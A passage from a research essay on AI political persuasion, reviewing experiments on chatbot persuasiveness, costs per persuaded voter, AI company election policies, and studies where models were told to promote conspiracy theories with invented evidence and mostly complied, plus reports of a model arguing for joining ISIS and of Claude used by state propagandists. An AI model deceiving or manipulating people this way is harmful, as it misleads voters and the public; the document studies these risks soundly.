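Ordinary chatbots may matter more to extremists than the ones they build themselves. The Grok episode exposed a mainstream audience to a claim popular with white nationalists, and in FAR.AI's tests, a general-purpose model argued for joining ISIS when prompted. A recruiter with access to such a model does not need a special platform and would leave even less evidence than Gab did.

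### Resources without good intentions

Of the groups in this section, states and contractors best fit the first step of the optimistic argument. They have money and staff, and some adopted AI text within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they used it to deceive people. Running hundreds of fake people over several years requires paid staff, so the well-funded actors behind false accounts tend to be the less responsible ones, contrary to the optimistic view that funding and responsibility usually go together. The Russian operation in Latin America, for example, had employees, managers and reports to head office.

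In open conversations, the order of adoption looks more like the one Gibson described for earlier digital tools. Challengers experimented in 2023 and 2024, and by 2026 a committee with millions of dollars was texting an entire state's undecided voters. Neither the challengers nor the committee was fringe. Extremists started at about the same time as the challengers but have not visibly reached a large audience.

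Scientific knowledge seems to have made little difference to who adopted these tools first. Health agencies used chatbots during the pandemic, but these answered questions and were not designed to persuade. There is no comparable public record of chatbot use by the agencies' opponents.

The table gives the earliest known use for each type of actor. A date marked "exposed" is when outsiders found out, so the use began earlier.

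| Type of actor | Earliest known use | Date | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan media network | AI-made faces on accounts linked to The BL | December 2019 (exposed) | Start unknown |
| Health agency | WHO's digital assistant Florence | COVID-19 pandemic | Exact date uncertain; its generative successor dates from April 2024 |
| Artists | Denmark's Synthetic Party | 2022 | Good, but hardly a real campaign |
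| Far-right party | AfD image | August 2022 | Uncertain as a first, since researchers checked only far-right accounts |
| State-linked propaganda site | AI-assisted articles on DCWeekly | September 2023 | Good for this site; others may have started earlier |
| Mainstream party | Text tools at the BBB and Volt in the Netherlands | By November 2023 | Start unknown; public only because the parties told a journalist |
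| Candidate for office | Daniels's phone caller | December 2023 | Good for voice calls; private use of text may be older |
| Wealthy supporters of a candidate | Dean Phillips chatbot | January 2024 | Good |
| Platform popular with extremists | Gab's AI characters | January 2024 | Good for a public launch; private use unknown |
| Contractor | Israeli marketing firm's false accounts | May 2024 (exposed) | Start unknown |
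| AI company | Grok's remarks about South Africa | May 2025 | Doubtful, since xAI called the change unauthorised |
| Vaccine-critical group | None documented | Unknown | Absence of records, not evidence of late adoption |

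## Do money and access buy more persuasive AI?

Experiments since 2024 suggest that money buys reach much more reliably than persuasiveness. Defend Our Courts could afford to text 1.1 million voters in Wisconsin, which few insurgents could. If money also reliably bought a more persuasive chatbot, rich actors would reach more people and persuade a larger share of them.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

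*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions, and compared the results with a control group to estimate how much each change added to persuasion.

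| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Only a few companies and states can pay for ten times as much computing power, and it adds less to a model's persuasiveness than a sentence or two of instructions, which cost nothing. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some popular techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

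Personal data helped little. No method of tailoring arguments added more than one point, even when the model had a participant's age, gender, party and reasons for holding a view. This is evidence against the common expectation that whoever has the most data will have the most persuasive AI.

A company's routine training decisions can matter more than model size. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

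The persuasion training that worked best used a second model as a judge. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the judge predicted which one would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models.

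That would take more than downloading Llama, though. The judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with known results. A group that wanted to avoid OpenAI would need an open-weight judge, which the experiments did not test, and the conversations to train it. At the rate in Barnes's sketch, $20 an hour with ten minutes per conversation, that many conversations would cost about $188,000, which a national party could afford far more easily than a lone extremist.

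The more persuasive settings tended to produce more errors. Across all the experiments, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings largely agreed with those of professionals. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, roughly ten of them inaccurate. Its accuracy was 62% under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive. Experiments that compare true and false claims test this more directly.

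This trade-off adds to the cost of checking answers, which a health agency has to bear and a seller of a fake cure does not.

### Chatbots against canvassers and debaters

Rich campaigns have traditionally bought persuasiveness by hiring skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert persuaders are still better than AI. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked with a persuader without being told whether it was human. The AI models were all leading commercial ones and were told to supply information.

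AI beat a sample of ordinary internet users by 8.2 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6. Its smallest lead was 4.6 points, over 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and they could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

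Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This restriction cut its replies from 294 words, written almost instantly, to 55 words after a minute and a half, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

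So AI's advantage over experts came mainly from producing more material, faster. Every modern chatbot can do that, which implies that most of the gain comes from using any capable model and that paying for the best one adds less. The Llama result supports this, since a small free model had more than half the effect of the best commercial one even before persuasion training. But the researchers slowed down only leading commercial models, so they did not show that a weak model would match those models at the same speed. Given Llama's 6 points, it probably would not.

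Well-funded campaigns can also make better use of people than the experiment allowed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters had to type every reply. A campaign with good staff could give its volunteers a library of checked answers to paste in.

The same British canvassers also competed with AI at raising money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Even a small charity without the money to hire the firm could pay to use the model.

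Most of these effects faded. In the earlier experiments, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36–42% of the initial shift after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. A campaign would therefore have to get people to talk shortly before a vote or get them to talk repeatedly.

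### The price of a persuaded voter

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, but a campaign has to find people who will talk to its bot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what that costs.

In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, chatbots and persuasive videos were about equally effective. In the first experiment, both raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. About 5 points of that gain remained five weeks later. If those 5 points last, a campaign needs about 20 conversations to gain one supporter.

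The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram advertisements, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI cost only about five cents per conversation. By comparison, the British canvassers earned £140 an hour in the experiments, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. Nearly all the money spent on the AI conversations went on finding people and persuading them to start, and a cheaper or better model would hardly change that cost.

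Chen and colleagues used unskippable YouTube advertisements to represent conventional campaigning. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views. The researchers assumed that an advertisement has 1% as much effect on YouTube as in a survey. That would be an effect of 0.05 percentage points, at a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

That comparison heavily favours the chatbot. For the advertisements, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive in real life and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would cut the cost of the advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole survey effect would survive, even though people recruited through Facebook and Instagram engaged less than those from Prolific. The figures of $48 to $74 against $100 are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are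 cheaper. The researchers present the calculation as a rough bounding exercise and acknowledge both assumptions.

The number of willing people limits how many votes chatbots can win more than the price does. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the bot. About the same share of people in Wisconsin replied to Defend Our Courts. If half of all American adults saw the advertisement and responded at that rate, the campaign would get about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the advertisement came from a university, which people tend to trust more than a campaign, and the most willing people would probably respond first.

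### Newer models against campaign advertisements

AI models have improved since that estimate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In the first round, conversations with AI raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. Against a higher minimum wage, AI gained 13.6 points and an advertisement 5.9. (The second advertisement figure is an adjusted estimate from the 2025 study, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page.)

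Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to more capable models, but the researchers also changed the chatbots' instructions in 2025, telling them to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. This approach resembles the deep canvassing that did poorly in the British experiments. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much per conversation. Better models may therefore explain only part of the gain. If the lasting effect also grew by half, from 5 points to 7.5, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $32 and $49.

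Some models were noticeably more persuasive than others. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people on the minimum wage, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5, 13.6% for Gemini 3 and 10.7% for Grok 4. But anyone who accepts the companies' terms can rent models like these, so a campaign gains more from picking a persuasive model than from spending more.

Campaigns need to test models to choose well, because prompting advice based on one model may not apply to another. The instruction to use facts and evidence, copied from the British experiments, seemed to help Claude slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 showed a similar but smaller drop in August. A campaign that used GPT-5 and followed the best published advice would have lost nearly half of its effect without knowing it. At Prolific's price of $2.39 per conversation, a test the size of the November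 round (6,157 people) would cost about $15,000. Most national parties could pay that for every new model, but a small group would have to guess or wait for published results.

### What resources still buy

An audience is probably the most valuable thing money buys. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reach of political content varies far more than its persuasiveness. A mediocre bot that moves people by 9 points in 100,000 conversations would produce nearly seven times as much total opinion change as an excellent one that moves them by 13 points in 10,000. Fringe actors with a large following already could have this advantage too, as Father Coughlin did.

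Voter data still matters, though mainly for deciding whom to contact. Knowing a voter's age and party barely improved the arguments, but Defend Our Courts used data to find undecided voters and so avoided paying to text people who had already made up their minds. A national party that has maintained a database for years can do this better than a new group.

Money also pays for staff to check a bot's claims, read its conversations and respond when it produces something embarrassing. This work makes a bot safer for an established actor to use, but not necessarily more persuasive. An actor with no reputation to protect can skip this work, so part of the richer side's spending only makes up for having more to lose.

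AI companies have early access to new models and to versions without safeguards, which no customer can buy. They also control the training that made one version of GPT-4o much more persuasive than another. There is little evidence that a company could secretly use these advantages to win votes, since hidden persuasion barely moved opinion in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment. A company could have more influence by deciding whom to serve and, even when customers have equal access, which positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a supplier could tilt a referendum this way if both sides rented the same model.

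### Rules that bind visible campaigns

AI companies already decide which political uses to allow. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans the use of its services to create campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, decide which voters get which message or run a public campaign chatbot. These uses are banned even if a person reviews each message. Campaigns can still use the models for internal memos, data analysis and speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed in October that the ban on mass campaign messages would stay for the midterms. A bot like the one in Wisconsin would break these rules if it ran on an OpenAI model.

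Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules. In August 2025 it replaced a blanket restriction on political content with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules that took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these rules drop the general ban on personalised voter targeting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still prohibits fake personas, misleading claims about candidates and mass messages to voters that hide their AI origin, and it requires public chatbots to disclose that they are AI. So a campaign can now apparently use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to run a persuasion bot that is accurate and discloses that it is AI.

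Both companies' rules apply to every customer, but they can enforce them only against customers they notice. Campaigns and their suppliers are easy to notice because they advertise, talk to journalists and report their spending. In 2023 OpenAI objected to how another company advertised its technology for political use, which Futurism's *This is what it took?* describes as the first known case of its kind. The following January OpenAI suspended the developer of the Dean Phillips bot. Ordinary users had less trouble. A Washington Post investigation, covered in 2023 by Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, found that ChatGPT would readily produce campaign material that OpenAI's rules prohibited.

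Newer models are no more likely to refuse. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, only one conversation contained a refusal to persuade. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't have to worry about refusals or suspensions. The rules therefore place more restrictions on a well-known party that wants to use ChatGPT than on an anonymous group that never relied on it.

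The party can get around this by using an open-weight model or switching to a company with looser rules. Given how well a small trained model did, switching might reduce the party's persuasive effect by only a few points. A party that values its reputation may still hesitate to use a model whose maker offers no safeguards or support.

Governments may be able to use their institutional standing to negotiate terms that ordinary subscribers cannot get. Anthropic's policy allows it to adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, though the clause does not mention persuasion.

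Defenders of these rules can reply that the rules also keep covert users from getting the strongest models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether models could plan and run an influence operation on their own. With safeguards, the company's latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only the two strongest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, and they would still have needed a lot of human direction. Access to the best models may therefore matter more for running a whole operation than for persuading one person in a chat. A covert group that had to use a weaker model would need to do more of the work itself.

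But the safeguards sometimes fail. In Anthropic's simulated conversations with people trying to run influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. In October 2026 Anthropic said that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. These well-funded actors got access to a leading model despite the rules.

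Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke its election rules, or about five in a one-week sample of 250,000. This suggests that ordinary users rarely make such requests, but it is weak evidence about covert operations, because one customer can run a hundred false personas, and a professional operation may not use the consumer app that Anthropic sampled.

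The defenders' reply is strongest for large covert operations, where the best models have a clear lead and companies can look for suspicious patterns across accounts. It is weaker for persuasive chatbots, since a small model that anyone can download is already almost as persuasive as the best models. Even for covert operations, the protection would last only until someone released an open-weight model capable of running them, because nobody could take that model back.

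## Does AI persuade better for true claims than for false ones?

If AI argued more persuasively for true claims than for false ones, it would matter less who used it first. A health agency that started using AI a year after a seller of fake cures could expect to win people back more easily than the seller had won them. This advantage could come from people, if they can tell good evidence from bad, or from the models, if they argue badly for things they have learned are false. A hostile user can retrain or replace a model but can't easily change people's judgement, so an advantage from people would be far more secure.

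There are reasonable arguments on both sides. A true claim usually has more evidence behind it, and people respond better to strong arguments than to weak ones. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and few people check it mid-conversation.

### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

Much of the optimism comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as the need for certainty or control, which implied that evidence would do little to change them. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. People who believe the same theory may have different reasons, and a committed believer often knows more details than the person arguing with him.

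In two studies, researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each of them to describe it and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk each person out of the belief in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about something else. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second, a reduction of about 20%. When the researchers asked the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant fading of the effect.

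The conversations worked less well on people who cared most about their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was an imprecisely estimated 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). People with little trust in institutions or in AI also moved less. Loyal members of a fringe movement probably share this commitment and distrust, so they would be harder to win back than the average participant.

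Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which the Anti-Defamation League published, later tested more deeply rooted beliefs. It studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about working from home did, and by 9.3 points more than only telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The counterevidence therefore seems to account for most of the effect. Attitudes towards Jews improved by 7.3 points among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, but not in the sample as a whole. The effect on belief was weaker among the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

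By the researchers' main estimate, about half of the effect on belief remained after a month, which looks much less durable than the 2024 result. In the treated group, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 a month later, so 80% of the original drop remained. The gap between the groups narrowed mostly because belief also fell among people who had never had the conversation.

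These experiments show that evidence can change the minds of people thought to be immune to it. But the AI argued only against the theories, so the experiments didn't test whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for them.

### Arguing for the theory instead

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and kept those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each person then talked to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

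The first three studies had 2,724 participants and used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A fourth, with 1,272 participants, used four of the most advanced models at the time. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every study except the third.

| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
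| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

In the first study, the AI was about as good at spreading a false belief as at reducing one. Its 1.5-point advantage when arguing for the theory could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.0-point advantage for arguing against the theory to a 4.0-point advantage for arguing for it, so a large average advantage for truth is unlikely. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference in the second study, where the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to.

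People also thought better of the AI that misled them. In the first study, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the AI that argued against the theory. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8, and found it less adversarial. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but by more after the misleading one (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they found half plausible, so the truthful AI had to contradict them. (The paper also reports that people rated the AI arguing against the theory higher when the researchers pooled all four studies, which is hard to reconcile with these results and with its own conclusions.)

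Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first study, 16% of participants who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds dramatically.

Part of this difference may come from the scale, though. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, because the scale stops at 100. The average participant started at 55, so more people had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise.

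### Misleading people with accurate facts

The misleading AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, the fact-checker rated 23% of its supporting claims false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. Yet the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. Among the three models that usually complied in the fourth study, Gemini 3 Pro made the most false claims when promoting a theory (89%) and raised belief the least, while Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest (41%) and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that more false claims would have made the AI more persuasive.

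David Rand, who worked on several of these experiments, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A bot that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones and uses worse ones. This fits the British experiments, in which the instructions that made chatbots most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

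An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false. It could accurately describe an old case in which a government lied, leave out everything that makes the new case different, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. Fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time would find no errors.

### An instruction to be accurate

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them stayed about the same.

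The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as the researchers had asked. It often presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model tried to promote the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect. These figures imply that about three points of the seven-point drop came from the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and about four from weaker arguments in the rest.

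A hostile operator would leave the instruction out, but it is useful to a party or health agency that doesn't want its chatbot to mislead people. An AI company can also build the same constraint into a model, and OpenAI seems to have done something like this with GPT-5.2. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average.

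But Claude, Grok and Gemini promoted the theories in 88–97% of conversations, so anyone GPT-5.2 refused could have used one of them instead. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Even if every company copied GPT-5.2, a group could still run an open-weight model without such a constraint. Because the advantage for true claims comes from GPT-5.2 itself, it protects people only from operators who have to use that model.

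### Can a correction undo the damage?

After the measurements, everyone who had talked to the misleading AI had a second conversation, in which another AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, this reduced belief in the theory by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before either conversation. In the second study, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

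However, the conditions for correction were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, and all the misled participants took part. Before it began, they read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. The correcting AI also had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. A health agency would seldom know who had talked to a hostile chatbot, let alone what it had told them.

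Getting people to accept the correction would be even harder. About 1% of people replied to the Wisconsin chatbot. If the same share of misled people agreed to be corrected, and the correction worked as well as in the first study, average belief among all misled people would fall by about 0.2 points, after rising by 13.6. Rabb and colleagues also call engagement a central challenge and worry that some people would see a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories as part of the conspiracy.

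Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected everyone immediately, as ethics required. The 2024 experiment followed people for two months after an AI had argued against their theories, but there is no comparable figure for people whom an AI had persuaded to believe a theory. If false beliefs fade faster than corrections do, true claims have an advantage that none of these experiments could detect. False beliefs could also last longer than corrections, particularly if new believers join a forum where others keep encouraging them.

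The results are also limited because the participants were uncertain to begin with. This made the comparison fair, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways. The studies of believers suggest that AI can also correct people with firmer views. But there is no equivalent test of whether AI can persuade people who firmly reject a theory to believe it, so the results may exaggerate the danger to them.

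### What people would post

The difference between persuasion for true claims and for false ones was much clearer in what people were willing to share publicly. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it.

When the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Among only the conversations in which the model complied, arguing against a theory still changed people's posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

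Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, this advantage for true claims comes from people, so a hostile operator can't remove it by changing models. It would slow the spread of false beliefs from person to person.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not let anyone publish the posts, so this is evidence about intentions. Conspiracy theories are also unusually embarrassing to share. Someone who would hesitate to post that the moon landing was fake might happily repeat a false rumour about a politician he already dislikes. An operator with a network of fake accounts doesn't need the people it persuades to post anything, because it can post from those accounts.

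### When little is known yet

An AI arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of investigations, but it has much less material when the event is new. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether an AI could reduce such beliefs in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They studied 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about the event.

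Arguing with the AI reduced belief by 7.0 points after the first event and 7.5 after the second, compared with a conversation about something else. That is roughly half the effect in the 2024 study, although the samples and models differed. The AI also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a plain list of the known facts did, so conversation helped even when there was little information to convey.

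Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the AI relied less on evidence than it did with older theories. It more often urged people to be cautious while so little was known, asked them questions that encouraged reflection, or told them to look for credible sources.

The evidence for lasting benefits is mixed. When police caught another gunman near Trump two months later, people who had earlier argued with the AI had about half the odds of believing the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan a few weeks later.

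A promoter of conspiracy theories can invent a motive or an accomplice on the first day, without waiting for an investigation. No one seems to have measured how well AI would persuade people of such claims just after a real event. If it persuades as well as it does for older theories, the false side would have its biggest advantage in the first days, when many people are forming their opinions.

### Elections

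Nearly all the conspiracy theories that participants named were false, so the truth was clearly on one side. But in an election, both sides make true and false claims. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They also tested AI persuasion on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

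In the United States, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

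The researchers had told the models to rely on facts, but in all three countries the AI arguing for the more right-wing candidate was less accurate. The table shows the gap in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much each AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for its candidate, compared with people who talked to the opposing AI. The figures for Canada and Poland are from conversations under the ordinary instructions, before the researchers tried restricting the use of facts or personal details.

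| Election | Accuracy gap | Gain for the first candidate | Gain for the second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Harris, Trump | 22.5 points in favour of the Harris AI | 3.1 percentage points | 2.2 |
| Canada: Carney, Poilievre | 2.2 points in favour of the Carney AI | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 6.3 points in favour of the Trzaskowski AI | 9.5 | 6.3 |

The less accurate AI did not fall furthest behind in the United States, where the accuracy gap was by far the largest. It should have if accuracy made an AI much more persuasive. The Trump AI gained about 70% as much as the Harris AI, while in Poland the Nawrocki AI gained about 65% as much as its opponent despite a much smaller accuracy gap. In Canada the less accurate AI gained slightly more than its opponent. The uncertainty ranges for the two sides overlap in every country, and the candidates differ in many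 ways besides their chatbots' accuracy, so these figures can't rule out a modest advantage for truth. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee also observed that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success.

Voters responded to facts, or to what looked like facts. In Canada, the AI arguing for Poilievre increased his vote share by 7.2 percentage points from before the conversation to after it, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

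An automated fact-checker produced the accuracy scores, so a biased checker could have created the gap. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared the checker's ratings of 207 news articles with those of three professional fact-checkers. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average rating, while the professionals' own ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with each other. Lin and colleagues also had a panel of about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans judge 80 statements from the American experiment, and on average the panel agreed with the checker's verdict on each one. However, the checker sometimes treated opinion as inaccuracy, so the scores measure a mixture of falsehood and slant. For example, it gave one paragraph in praise of Harris a score of 0 for being subjective and biased.

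The American gap also appeared in the first replies of 12 other models, including six open-weight ones. But in Massachusetts the AIs for and against psychedelics were about equally accurate, so models aren't always less accurate when arguing for one side of a political question than for the other. Vargiu and Nai think the gaps reflect imbalances in what the models "know". Alternatively, the models may have repeated claims by the candidates and their supporters, and one side's claims may have been less accurate.

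### Discrediting an accurate chatbot

Even an accurate chatbot needs people to listen with an open mind. In the experiment behind *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three rounds of messages to talk people out of a misconception about economics and towards the view that most academic economists share. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

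A fringe group could use this against a health agency or a rival party without adopting any AI. It would only have to convince its followers that the other side's chatbot is partisan, which may be easier than answering the chatbot's arguments. Gab's founder was making this claim before Gab had any chatbots.

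## Can a side that starts later catch up?

The side that starts first can keep some of its advantage by getting its audience to distrust its rivals' chatbots. But it helps a latecomer that opinions drift back after a conversation ends, and that it can answer whatever the other side says once it has the tool.

The side that starts first may keep an audience and useful data, as well as the opinions it has changed. Father Coughlin's listeners stayed with him as he moved to the fringe, so an audience can outlast the message that attracted it. A campaign that has talked to voters for a year can also use the transcripts to train a better persuader. Such data can go out of date, though, as the advice to rely on facts did with GPT-5.

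### Hearing the other side weeks later

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which people read competing arguments about a political issue, either together or days or weeks apart. Arguments read together tended to cancel out, but when people read them separately, most ended up closer to the one they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

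But people who evaluated each message as it arrived formed an opinion and kept it, so they gave more weight to what they had heard first.

With most voters, then, a latecomer who speaks just before an election could do better than a rival who spoke months earlier and not since. My guess is that AI conversations might weaken this advantage, because they ask people to state and defend their views, which could make more people evaluate arguments as they hear them. In the experiments where one AI rebutted another's conspiracy theory, the rebuttal came within minutes, so they didn't test the effect of a delay of several weeks.

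### A toy model of a head start

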